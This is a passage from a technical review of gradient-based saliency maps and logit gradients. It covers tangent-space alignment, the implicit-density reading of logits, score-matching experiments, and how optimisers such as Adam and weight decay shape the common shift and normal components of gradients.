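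Adversarial training raised the fraction of the gradient along the data on all four datasets where Bordt and colleagues tried it. They also tracked a standard network during training and found that its gradient started out no better aligned with the data than a random vector. The fraction rose quickly in the first steps and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely, a decline that adversarial training avoided.

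The gradients of a network trained on random labels still reflected some of the structure of the images. A high fraction of the gradient along the data therefore doesn't prove that the gradient picks out the features that distinguish the classes.

A classifier's predictions on the data also don't determine the fraction. By the extension theorem, an engineer can enlarge or shrink the normal part without changing any of those predictions, which can move the fraction almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The measure is useful only if the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best image generators of the time needed codes nearly as long as the images, which would give even a random vector a fraction close to 1.

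### What people preferred

Bordt and colleagues asked 30 students, most of them without experience in machine learning, to compare pairs of images. The researchers did not mention explanations or manifolds. In the CIFAR10 task, each participant chose 10 times which map better highlighted the object in a photograph. In each of the two MNIST32 tasks, they chose 20 times which image was more structured. Participants could also answer that the two were similar.

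| Comparison | Average fractions | Chose the lower | Chose the higher | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10: gradient against Gradient times Input | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 | 217 | 47 |
| MNIST32: normal part against tangent part | 0 and 1 | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| MNIST32: two attributions for one image | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 | 315 | 142 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and Bordt and colleagues call the study strong evidence for their hypothesis. It is strong evidence that people find tangent attributions more structured, but this is not very surprising, because the tangent directions of a set of digits are differences between slightly different digits, so any combination of them looks like strokes. Bordt and colleagues observe that even a random tangent vector looks structured.

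The CIFAR10 task comes closer to testing explanation, but it used only 15 photographs. It also gives Gradient times Input an unfair advantage, because some of the object's outline in those maps can come from the photograph itself. None of the tasks tested whether a map was right about the classifier.

Another experiment on MNIST32 has the same weakness. The remove-and-retrain benchmark deletes the pixels that a method ranks as important, trains a new classifier on what is left and records how far its accuracy drops. Gradient times Input did best of the attribution methods. But Bordt and colleagues also ranked pixels by how closely each one lined up with the tangent space, without using the classifier, and this ranking beat every attribution method. They note that this ranking would fail on images that contain extra objects irrelevant to the class.

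### A perfect classifier whose gradient leaves the data

Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can generalise well without having well-aligned gradients. For any number of input dimensions above one, they construct a data manifold and a classifier with zero test error whose gradient lies along the manifold for more than 49% of inputs and at right angles to it for another 49%. The classifier is a two-layer network of infinite width that separates the classes by the largest possible margin, and earlier theory links such classifiers to ordinary training. A simulation with a finite two-layer network showed the same effect.

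The outline of a square illustrates the idea in two dimensions. The data lie on the four sides and are labeled "left" or "right" depending on the sign of the horizontal coordinate $x_1$, with a small gap around $x_1 = 0$ separating the classes. The maximum-margin classifier depends only on $x_1$, and its gradient is the same horizontal vector at every data point. This vector is parallel to the top and bottom sides and normal to the left and right sides. The full proof uses a closed curve in $d$ dimensions, with half its length parallel to the $x_1$ axis and half perpendicular to it.

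Bordt and colleagues conclude that aligning gradients with the data requires some change to the network or its training. The square also gives a reason to doubt projection. On its left and right sides, small realistic changes to an input do not affect $x_1$, so the projected gradient is zero and the map is blank, even though the classifier relies only on $x_1$. The unprojected gradient correctly identifies $x_1$ as the feature used.

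A defender of projection can point out that another function could make the same predictions on the whole square and slope the opposite way on the square's right side. But this only makes the normal part of the gradient unreliable. It doesn't make a blank map a good explanation of this classifier.

Bordt and colleagues claim only that alignment is necessary for an explanation, not that it is enough. A method that returned a random tangent vector would be perfectly aligned but unrelated to the model. It would fail a basic sanity check that randomises a network's weights and tests whether the attribution changes. Bordt and colleagues therefore require an explanation to relate to both the model and the data.

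The claim of necessity is more controversial. They hold that attributions without a meaningful relationship to the data are not explanations, "even if they were highly salient to the model". An engineer who wants to know how a classifier will respond to corrupted or manipulated images has reason to disagree, because those images can lie off the manifold.

### Keeping the path on the manifold

Later work has mostly adapted Integrated Gradients. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher et al., 2024) replaces the straight line from baseline to input with a geodesic, the shortest path that stays on the manifold. Zaher et al. report clearer attribution maps and much greater resistance to targeted attacks on them.

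Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, start from a method that builds its path step by step, changing the pixels with the smallest gradients first to avoid noisy regions. Changing a few pixels at a time usually leads off the manifold, because neighbouring pixels in real images vary together. They therefore take the steps in an autoencoder's code instead. At each step they compute the gradient with respect to the code, move the entries with the smallest gradients towards the input's code, and decode the result into an image. This outperformed earlier path methods in their tests on three datasets and three kinds of classifier.

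The gradient with respect to the code is $J_D^\top \nabla f$. For an ideal decoder, it depends only on the tangent part of $\nabla f$, so two models that agree on the data would produce the same path. But each pixel's final score is the change in that pixel at each step times its entry in the full input gradient, summed over all steps, so the normal part can still affect the scores.

In the loan example, if income and taxes rise together from zero, every point on the path obeys the tax rule. The altered weights still give income and taxes the same huge, opposite scores as Gradient times Input did. Staying on the manifold has the benefit of avoiding gradients at unrealistic inputs, but one would also have to project the gradients to make the scores for individual features independent of the normal part.

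In *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025) change the baseline instead of the path. For each image, they search for the baseline that puts the largest share of the attribution in the tangent space. In three example images, this share was 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.05 to 0.24 for common baselines such as a black image.

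Simpson and colleagues square the fraction, so their numbers are not comparable with those of Bordt and colleagues. With squaring, the average for a random vector is $k/d$, about 0.05 for CIFAR10, but they compare their results with $\sqrt{k/d}$, about 0.22. Their finding that common baselines do worse than chance on CIFAR10 may therefore not hold.

Optimising the alignment also treats a necessary condition as a goal. A black baseline roughly represents the absence of a picture, but a baseline that an algorithm selects for each image because it produces a well-aligned map has no such meaning. The maps look clear, but Simpson and colleagues didn't test whether they describe the classifier more accurately.

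### Evidence from language models that the normal part is useful

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, November 2026) applied projection inside language models. The paper studied the J-lens, which translates a model's intermediate state into words. The J-lens averages the Jacobian of the final layer with respect to an earlier one over many texts, and uses this average to predict which words the earlier state will make more likely. The derivatives are with respect to internal activations instead of inputs, but the geometry is the same, since the activations that occur in practice also fill only a small part of the available space.

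Mackey and colleagues prove that the normal part of this average can differ between models that behave identically on the data. They also altered a model so that the readout changed completely while the model's outputs stayed almost the same. They therefore expected a version of the J-lens built only from tangent parts to be more trustworthy and to keep most of the useful signal.

It did substantially worse. In tests on three models with three to seven billion parameters, much of the J-lens's ability to identify the right words came from the normal part. The researchers suggest that training favours simple functions, and that this makes a network's behaviour off the manifold informative even though the data don't determine it. The test results count against treating the normal part as noise.

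The result does not directly apply to a gradient at one input. At individual points, the tangent and normal parts were each about as large as expected from their number of dimensions. But the tangent parts pointed in different directions for different texts, so in the middle and later layers they largely cancelled when averaged. A saliency map for a single image does not average across inputs in this way. Mackey and colleagues give this cancellation, together with their use of internal activations, as a likely reason why projection worked better for Anders and colleagues.

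They also acknowledge that the projection depends on how one measures distance, just as the earlier example depended on the units of income and taxes. They argue that ordinary distance is a reasonable choice in these models, which rescale their internal states to a standard length before using them, but they consider the question unsettled.

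## The view that logit gradients describe the data distribution

Maps of logit gradients in ordinary networks often roughly follow the object in the picture rather than looking like noise, even though a common shift can turn a logit gradient into anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a classifier's logits contain a rough model of what the inputs of each class look like, and that logit gradients describe this model instead of the classifier's decision.

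### Reading logits as log-densities

A softmax exponentiates the logits at one input and divides by their sum over the classes. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, divide by a total over all classes and all possible inputs instead:

$$p(x, i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \int e^{f_j(x')}\, dx' .$$

This is a joint probability density for an input and its class. Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, because that requires integrating over every possible image, but $Z$ is the same for all of them. Summing over the classes gives a density for inputs alone, $p(x) = \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} / Z$. Dividing $p(x, i)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the usual softmax probability. The same logits therefore define both a classifier and a density over inputs, which Srinivas and Fleuret call the implicit density model.

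Within class $i$, the density is $p(x \mid i) = e^{f_i(x)} / Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the integral of $e^{f_i}$ over all inputs. Taking logarithms and differentiating removes the constant $Z_i$:

$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i).$$

This is a proper density only if $Z$ is finite. It is finite for pixel values between 0 and 1, but for the linear logits of the three-class example, the inputs would have to be restricted to a limited range.

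On this reading, a large entry in a logit gradient marks a pixel where a small change would make the picture more or less typical of its class. That pixel need not help distinguish the class from others. For example, if photographs of every class usually have smooth skies, a speck in the sky makes a picture less typical of every class, so the logit gradient can be large there.

### Splitting the gradient into two parts

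The definition of softmax gives $f_i = \log p_i + \log \sum_j e^{f_j}$, and therefore

$$\nabla f_i = \underbrace{\nabla \log p_i}_{\text{decision}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \sum_j e^{f_j}}_{\text{density of inputs}} .$$

The second part equals $\sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$, the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, and is the same for every class. A common shift $g$ adds $\nabla g$ to this part and does not change the first. In the three-class example, the gradients for class 1 at $(1, 1)$ split as follows.

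| | Logit gradient | Decision part | Density part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | (2, 0) | (0.670, −0.245) | (1.330, 0.245) |
| After the shift | (0, 5) | (0.670, −0.245) | (−0.670, 5.245) |

The decision part of the logit gradient contains the factor $1 - p_i$, which is only 0.001 when the class has a probability of 0.999. The density part then usually makes up nearly all of the gradient.

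The density part of a logit gradient can still carry information about the decision. In a yes-or-no classifier with logits $f$ and a fixed 0, the gradient of $f$ splits into a decision part, $(1-p)\nabla f$, and a density part, $p \nabla f$. Both point in the same direction, which the predictions fully determine. When common shifts are possible, however, the predictions don't guarantee that the density part carries information about the decision.

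### What a deletion test measures

The density reading also changes the meaning of the pixel-perturbation test, the common test that deletes the pixels a map ranks as unimportant. If the output is a logit and the deletion changes the image by $v$, then

$$f_i(x + v) - f_i(x) = \log \frac{p(x + v \mid i)}{p(x \mid i)} .$$

The map scores well if the altered image is about as probable as the original under the implicit density model. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that this score measures the density model's sensitivity, not the classifier's. The table shows the difference in the three-class example. Each row sets one feature to zero, starting from $(1, 1)$.

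| Deleted feature | Logit 1, original model | Logit 1, shifted model | Probability of class 1, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | falls by 2 | unchanged | falls from 0.665 to 0.212 |
| $x_2$ | unchanged | falls by 5 | rises from 0.665 to 0.787 |

A test based on the logit would give a high score to a map that marks only $x_1$ in the original model and only $x_2$ in the shifted one, although the two models make the same predictions. A test based on the probability gives the same result for both models.

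Images synthesised to maximise a logit, like those of Simonyan and colleagues, have a similar problem. Following the logit gradient uphill leads to a peak of the implicit density for that class. Adding the right amount of random noise at each step turns this into Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a density. The images therefore illustrate the implicit density model, and Srinivas and Fleuret doubt that such images reveal much about how the classifier tells classes apart.

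### Score-matching

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look structured because the implicit density model is close to the true data distribution. To test this, they needed a way to make the density model better or worse.

They used score-matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005 as a way to fit a density without knowing $Z$. The score is the gradient of a log-density, which here is the logit gradient. Score-matching minimises the average squared difference between the model's score and that of the true distribution:

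$$J = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\, \big\lVert \nabla \log p_\theta(x) - \nabla \log p_{\text{data}}(x) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The true score is unknown, but integration by parts removes it. In one dimension, let $s$ be the model's score. Expanding the square gives $\tfrac12 s^2$, a term that doesn't depend on the model, and the cross term

$$-\int p_{\text{data}}\; s\; \frac{p_{\text{data}}'}{p_{\text{data}}}\, dx = -\int s\, p_{\text{data}}'\, dx = \int s'\, p_{\text{data}}\, dx .$$

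The last step assumes that $s\,p_{\text{data}}$ vanishes at the edges of the range. In many dimensions the result is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(x)\big) + \tfrac12 \lVert \nabla \log p_\theta(x) \rVert^2 \Big] + \text{constant},$$

where the trace is the sum of the second derivatives, one for each input coordinate. Everything in the brackets depends only on the model, and one can average it over the training data.

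For example, let the data follow a bell curve with variance 1, and let the model's log-density be $-ax^2/2$ plus a constant. The second derivative is $-a$ and the average of $\tfrac12 a^2x^2$ is $\tfrac12 a^2$, so $J$ is $-a + \tfrac12 a^2$ plus a constant. $J$ is lowest at $a = 1$, where the model's variance matches the data's.

Computing the trace exactly for an image with 3,072 numbers would take too long at every training step. Srinivas and Fleuret estimate it by adding a small random vector $v$ to the image. The logit then changes by about $\nabla f_i \cdot v + \tfrac12 v^\top (\nabla^2 f_i)\, v$. If the entries of $v$ are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the first term averages to zero and the second to $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the trace, so

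$$\operatorname{trace}(\nabla^2 f_i) \approx \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[ f_i(x + v) - f_i(x) \big].$$

This takes one extra run of the network for each $v$, whereas the usual estimator takes two backward passes. The estimate is noisier, because the first term doesn't cancel exactly when averaged over a small number of random vectors. A smaller $\sigma$ makes the approximation more accurate but increases the noise.

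Srinivas and Fleuret made two further changes that made training possible. ReLU networks have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so they replaced ReLU with the smooth softplus function. They also added a small penalty on the square of the trace. Without it, the trace collapsed towards minus infinity, because the objective is best met by an infinitely sharp peak at every training image.

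### The CIFAR100 experiment

They trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally. The second added score-matching to the usual loss to improve the density model. The third used "anti-score-matching", which rewards a large trace up to a limit and should make the density model worse. The fourth added only a penalty on the squared length of the logit gradient, one of the two terms of score-matching.

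The density models were judged by their GAN-test score. Images were generated by starting from random inputs and following the gradient that increases a class's logit. The score is the share of these images that a separately trained classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
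| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were smoother and less noisy. These two networks also had the clearest gradient maps, and the anti-score-matched network had the noisiest.

Srinivas and Fleuret then ran a pixel-perturbation test, measuring accuracy instead of logits. They took the pixels with the smallest gradients and set them to the image's average pixel value. When they chose the pixels using each network's own gradients, the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks kept the most accuracy and the anti-score-matched network kept the least. This comparison isn't quite fair, because some networks may be more robust to damaged images.

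They therefore ran a second version in which all four networks' gradients chose the pixels, but only the ordinary network classified the damaged images. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks again did best, and were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels it could do without. Results on CIFAR10 followed the same pattern.

### How well the experiment supports the view

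The experiment is good evidence that gradient maps can vary a lot in quality between networks of similar accuracy. Anti-score-matching lowered accuracy by about three percentage points but made the maps much noisier. Maps were also clearer when the density model was better, as the hypothesis predicts.

Smoothness could also explain the same results. Anti-score-matching makes each logit curve upwards around the training images, while the gradient penalty makes it flatter. Flatter functions may have cleaner gradients whether or not they describe a density well. The gradient penalty has no term that fits the density's curvature, yet it beat score-matching on generated images, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret.

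In their appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret tried 20 combinations of score-matching settings. The best reached a GAN-test score of 85.64% with an accuracy of 75.37%, so score-matching can beat the gradient penalty. But only two of the 20 did, while seven scored below the ordinary network. Scores for neighbouring settings could differ by more than 20 points. They report no similar search for the gradient penalty, so the experiment doesn't establish which method gives better images.

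A more direct measurement counts against the view that ordinary training produces a good density model. Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to real images and computed the density ratio $e^{f_i(x+v) - f_i(x)}$. The ordinary network assigned higher density to the noisy images than to the real ones. Score-matching and the gradient penalty both improved this, which is unsurprising for score-matching because its trace estimate penalises exactly this rise of the logit under noise. But the hypothesis is supposed to explain the structured gradients of the ordinary network, which did worst on this test. A defender could reply that the density model might be wrong about noise and still be right about realistic changes, such as a slightly longer ear.

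Srinivas and Fleuret take the result with the borrowed gradients as evidence that density training makes gradients more explanatory, but a map that outlined the main object would probably do well too, since most classifiers can do without the background. When Bordt and colleagues ran the remove-and-retrain benchmark on their generated digits, a pixel ranking made without the classifier beat all the attribution methods they compared it with. Finding pixels that another network can do without is useful, but it doesn't require describing how that network works.

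None of this makes the density a property of the predictions. A common shift multiplies the unnormalised density by $e^{g(x)}$, and the choice

$$g(x) = \log q(x) - \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

turns the implicit input density into any density $q$ one likes. An engineer could give a classifier a perfect model of photographs, or a model in which only static is probable, without changing any prediction. This also suggests a cleaner experiment than the one on CIFAR100, which changed the decision part of the gradient along with the density part. One could freeze a classifier and train only a side network for $g$, so that any change in the logit maps would come from the density part alone.

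Grathwohl and colleagues describe this freedom as an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits" and use it to store a density. Cross-entropy trains the class probabilities as usual, while a second objective trains the density by raising it for real images and lowering it for images sampled from the model. Their network, JEM, reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier, and could also generate images. Cross-entropy alone doesn't reward a correct density, so if ordinary training does produce one, something else must be responsible. Srinivas and Fleuret leave this question open, but suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, may itself favour small gradients.

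### What later work found about these densities

Much of the later research on classifiers as density models connects them with adversarial training. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) found that images an attacker had altered slightly to cause any wrong answer were more probable than the originals under the model's own density. Images altered to cause a particular wrong answer were less probable. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) compared many kinds of attack on non-robust CIFAR10 and ImageNet classifiers and found that they shifted the density in different ways. During adversarial training, by contrast, attacked and natural images usually had similar densities. So ordinary classifiers can assign higher density to manipulated images than to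 real ones, much as they did to noise on CIFAR100.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* that the input gradients of standard classifiers lack semantic structure, and that following them produces adversarial noise instead of recognisable features. Their disagreement with the view that ordinary gradients are well structured is partly one of degree. In the digit experiment by Bordt and colleagues, ordinary gradients followed the data far more than chance would predict, but most of their length lay in other directions.

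Yin and colleagues train one network to classify images robustly and to generate them. To generate images, the network learns to tell real images from unrelated photographs that have been altered to increase the density it assigns them. They measure quality with the FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. On ImageNet, their best network scored 3.29, about the same as a specialised image generator's 3.30.

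They also prove which logits would be ideal under their objective, assuming perfect optimisation and unlimited data. For every realistic input $x$,

$$f_i(x) = \log p_{\text{data}}(i \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} = 0 .$$

All realistic images then have the same density, however common or rare they are, and no other image has a higher one. If the density is smooth, its gradient on real data is therefore zero, so the density part of the split disappears and a logit gradient there describes only the decision. Actual training does not reach this ideal, and Yin and colleagues suggest that their generator captures some of the variation in density in practice. Still, the proof weakens the link that the CIFAR100 experiment relied on, because a network can in principle generate good images without learning the true density.

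Their comparison on CIFAR10 fits with this. An adversarially trained classifier without any density objective had a lower FID (28.41) than JEM (38.4), which was trained explicitly as a density model. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training limits the length of every class's logit gradient, which would give it a similar effect to Srinivas and Fleuret's gradient penalty. Mirza and colleagues add that robust classifiers used as generators have to trade image quality against variety.

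In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether better density models give better explanations. They trained 11 versions of one network on ImageNet, varying the balance between JEM's two objectives with a weight $\alpha$ that ran from 0 (classification only) to 1 (density only). They then compared the networks' attribution maps with maps of where people had clicked to mark the informative parts of a picture.

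The match was best at $\alpha = 0.3$ and worse at both ends. Without the density objective, the maps were diffuse and fragmented, and with too much density training they became less focused on the object. This is consistent with a useful map needing both parts of the split, but the decline at high $\alpha$ may also reflect weaker classification, since the two objectives compete. The networks worked on compressed codes instead of pixels. Also, a map that agrees with people may not accurately describe the network, which may rely on features that people ignore.

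Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers had developed and tested joint models almost exclusively on images, so there is little basis for applying the density reading to a model such as one for loans.

### The same split in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise from random static in many small steps, can estimate the two parts of the split separately. One network estimates the density gradient $\nabla \log p(x)$, which points towards realistic images. To get an image of a particular class, engineers can add $\nabla \log p(i \mid x)$ from a classifier. Adding the same function of $x$ to every classifier logit doesn't change this second gradient or the resulting image, so the logits don't have to contain a density.

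Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, asked when a classifier with accurate probabilities also has an accurate gradient for classifier guidance. They measure the error of the probabilities by the average KL divergence from the true ones. If this is at most $\varepsilon^2$ and the classifier is sufficiently smooth, the average squared error of the gradient is at most $d\varepsilon$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. They show that this rate is essentially the best possible.

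Without the smoothness condition, this guarantee doesn't hold. Sahu and colleagues construct classifiers with a high-frequency ripple whose probabilities become increasingly accurate while the error in their gradients grows without limit. This is the sine-wave problem again, and it affects the decision part of the split, which common shifts don't change. The theorem averages over noisy versions of the data, which spread in every direction of the input space, so it also constrains the normal part of the gradient. A classifier trained only on clean images doesn't get this constraint.

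In practice, ordinary classifiers often do badly at this task. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) measured how abruptly a classifier's gradient changed from one denoising step to the next. A non-robust classifier's gradients were unstable and uninformative for guiding the process, while a robust classifier's were stable enough to use. *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) computed the density gradient from a frozen speech classifier's logits. It fed this gradient and the classifier's internal activations into a second network, trained with its own score-matching objective, rather than using the gradient directly to generate speech.

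## The view that training settles the gradient in practice

The common-shift proof and the extension theorem show how freely an engineer can change a classifier's gradients, but they don't establish what gradients a network has when nobody has tampered with it. Training starts from small random weights and changes them by a fixed rule, which may never produce the gradient changes that the proofs allow. For the simplest kinds of training, one can work out exactly what happens to the common shift and to the normal part.

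### Gradient descent never moves the average output row

Let $w_k$ be class $k$'s row in the last weight matrix, which multiplies the hidden features $h(x)$. For one training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to row $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - y_k)\, h(x),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to one and so do the $y_k$, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of them from the rows and therefore never changes the average row $\bar w$. The average logit is $\bar w^\top h(x)$, plus the average of any constants the layer adds, which stays fixed for the same reason.

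In the three-class example, when the input is $(1, 1)$ and the true class is class 1, the gradients for the three rows are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090 times $(1, 1)$, which sum to zero. The original and shifted models have the same probabilities, so they receive the same updates, and the difference of $(-2, 5)$ between their corresponding rows would remain after any amount of such training.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show that this also holds for stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that in the limit of small steps, the sums over classes are the only independent quantities that a softmax layer conserves regardless of the data, and find the same when the layer sits on top of a deep network. However, *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) shows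 that the average row keeps its initial value under cross-entropy but decays to zero under a squared-error loss.

Weight decay changes the picture. This common addition to training multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step. The loss pushes useful combinations of weights back up, but it never pushes on the average row, so after $t$ steps with learning rate $\tau$ and decay $\lambda$,

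$$\bar w_t = (1 - \tau\lambda)^t\, \bar w_0 .$$

With weight decay, a shift planted in the last matrix would fade, although Lerma and Lucas argued that later training would not undo a planted shift. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the average row of that matrix halves about every 14,000 steps.

Once the average row and the average constant are zero, the logits sum to zero at every input. Each logit then equals its difference from the mean logit. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change that difference, so the predictions fully determine the logit gradient. Even without weight decay, the leftover shift may be small. The average of $C$ random rows is about $1/\sqrt{C}$ as long as a typical row, or 3% for 1,000 classes, and training usually lengthens the individual rows. This would explain why Eriksson and colleagues got nearly identical heatmaps from raw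 logits and from logits minus the average of the other classes.

It also bears on the view that logits contain a model of the data distribution. If the logits add up to zero, then

$$\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} = -\frac{1}{C} \sum_j \log p_j(x),$$

so the implicit density of an input depends only on its class probabilities, and is highest where some classes are extremely improbable. Such a network can't store a separate density model in its common shift. For networks trained this way, the orderly logit gradients that puzzled Srinivas and Fleuret have a simpler explanation: nothing in training exploits the freedom.

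### Adam and rounding errors make the shift drift

Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's averaged gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so the updates to the rows no longer add up to zero. Marcotte and colleagues analyse a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient. In the three-class example, this version would raise both weights of the first row by the step size and lower those of the other two rows by the same amount, so the average row would move by a third of a step. With 1,000 classes and one training example, the average row would move by almost a full step.

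In real language models, the imbalance comes mainly from word frequency. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average squared gradient of a token's output vector is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore gets steps about 100 times larger relative to its gradient.

They trained models at nine combinations of model and dataset size, with up to 760 million parameters. Under Adam, the average output vector ended up 63% to 82% as long as a typical one. The gradient of a logit with respect to the last hidden state is that token's output vector, so the part common to all tokens made up most of the gradient's length at that layer. They then modified Adam to use one shared scale for all tokens, which makes the updates add up to zero again. This reduced the average vector's relative length to between 1% and 3%, and the test loss fell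 slightly in eight of the nine cases. The models also use these vectors to represent input words, which the derivation leaves out.

Ordinary training can therefore produce a large common shift by itself. This shift reflects word frequencies and the optimiser more than evidence about the next word, and it may be why GPT-2's raw logits are around −100. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) links the same drift to growing logits and notes that larger learning rates can amplify it. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) also traces the shift to Adam and proposes centring the output vectors.

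Rounding can break the balance too. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, describe how this happens when one logit is far larger than the rest. In single precision, a probability above about 0.99999997 rounds to 1, so the true class gets a gradient of exactly zero while the other classes still get tiny positive ones. The gradients no longer cancel, and *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) derives the resulting movement of the average row. The error is tiny, but Adam rescales small gradients and can turn it into substantial steps. Barron and colleagues' corrected softmax eliminated "slingshots", sudden jumps in the loss that can occur after a network has fitted its training data.

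Whether a raw logit gradient can be trusted therefore depends on how the network was trained, but subtracting the mean logit removes the need to check.

### Normal components in a linear model

The argument for the normal part is similar. Let a model's output be $w^\top x$, so that its input gradient is $w$ everywhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is some number times the training input $x$, and each update adds a multiple of a training input to $w$. If all the data lie on a plane through the origin and $n$ is perpendicular to it, then $n^\top x = 0$ for every input, and an update with weight decay gives

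$$n^\top w_{t+1} = (1 - \tau\lambda)\, n^\top w_t .$$

Without weight decay, the component of the gradient orthogonal to the span of the data keeps its random initial value throughout training. Weight decay shrinks this component to zero, so the gradient ends up in the span of the data.

In the loan example, further training on real applicants would leave the bank's addition of $1000 \times (0, 0.4, -1)$ in place. Weight decay would remove it, and the bar chart would again show that the decision depends on gender. If an honest bank trained with weight decay, tangent-space projection would leave its model's gradient unchanged. As with projection, how the gradient is split between income and taxes would still depend on their units, because weight decay penalises a weight of 2 more than a weight of 1 whatever the units are.

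This result also fails with Adam. For a woman with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, the input is $(-1, 0.5, 0.2)$, with signs $(-1, 1, 1)$. The dot product of the signs with $(0, 0.4, -1)$ is −0.6 instead of zero, so a sign-based update leaves the plane.

The plane must also pass through the origin. The four numbers that encode a DNA letter add up to 1, so the surface they lie on does not pass through it. Each update changes the weight of the letter that was present, which also changes the component perpendicular to that surface. Without weight decay, that component depends on the whole course of training.

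### Depth matters less than curvature

Flat data still constrain a network with hidden layers. Suppose the first layer computes $Ax$ plus constants, with a separate weight for every connection. The input gradient of any output is $A^\top q(x)$, where $q(x)$ collects the derivatives with respect to the first layer's results. Gradient descent changes $A$ only by adding products of the form $q\,x^\top$, so $An$ stays at its initial value for any direction $n$ perpendicular to all the data. The slope in that direction is $(An)^\top q(x)$, which combines random initial weights with derivatives that the trained layers determine. In this case, Anders and colleagues are right to call the normal part of the gradient essentially random, unless weight decay removes it.

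Real images are unlikely to leave such directions. If the manifold curves, a direction that is normal at one image can be tangent at another, and all the images together may span the whole input space. On the circle from the extension theorem, the horizontal direction is normal at $(1, 0)$ and tangent at $(0, 1)$. Because the network uses the same weights at both points, data near $(0, 1)$ also affect its horizontal slope at $(1, 0)$. Convolutional layers share weights even more widely, since they apply the same small filter across the whole image.

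So for a deep network on curved data, the normal part of the gradient no longer has to keep its initial value, and weight decay no longer guarantees that it vanishes. The normal part depends on how the network extends what it learned elsewhere. That extension could be close to noise or follow a sensible pattern, and we can only find out which by measuring.

### Robustness to noise that leaves the manifold

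Some training methods act on the gradient directly. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes the fact that robust networks have gradients that look meaningful to people to off-manifold robustness, meaning a network is less sensitive to noise that leaves the data manifold than to noise along it.

Let $u$ be random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and let $P^\perp$ keep only its normal part. For small noise, $f(x + u) - f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f \cdot u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2$. For the normal part of the noise, the average square is $\sigma^2 \lVert P^\perp \nabla f \rVert^2$. Therefore

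$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + P^\perp u) - f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u) - f(x)\big)^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\lVert P^\perp \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2} \qquad \text{as } \sigma \to 0 .$$

The left side measures sensitivity to off-manifold noise and the right side is the normal share of the gradient, so the two properties are the same for small noise. The tangent fractions that Bordt and colleagues measured therefore also quantify robustness to small off-manifold noise.

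The identity doesn't explain why robust training should favour one kind of direction, since the usual methods penalise sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues offer an argument based on a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which splits into a tangent part and a normal part:

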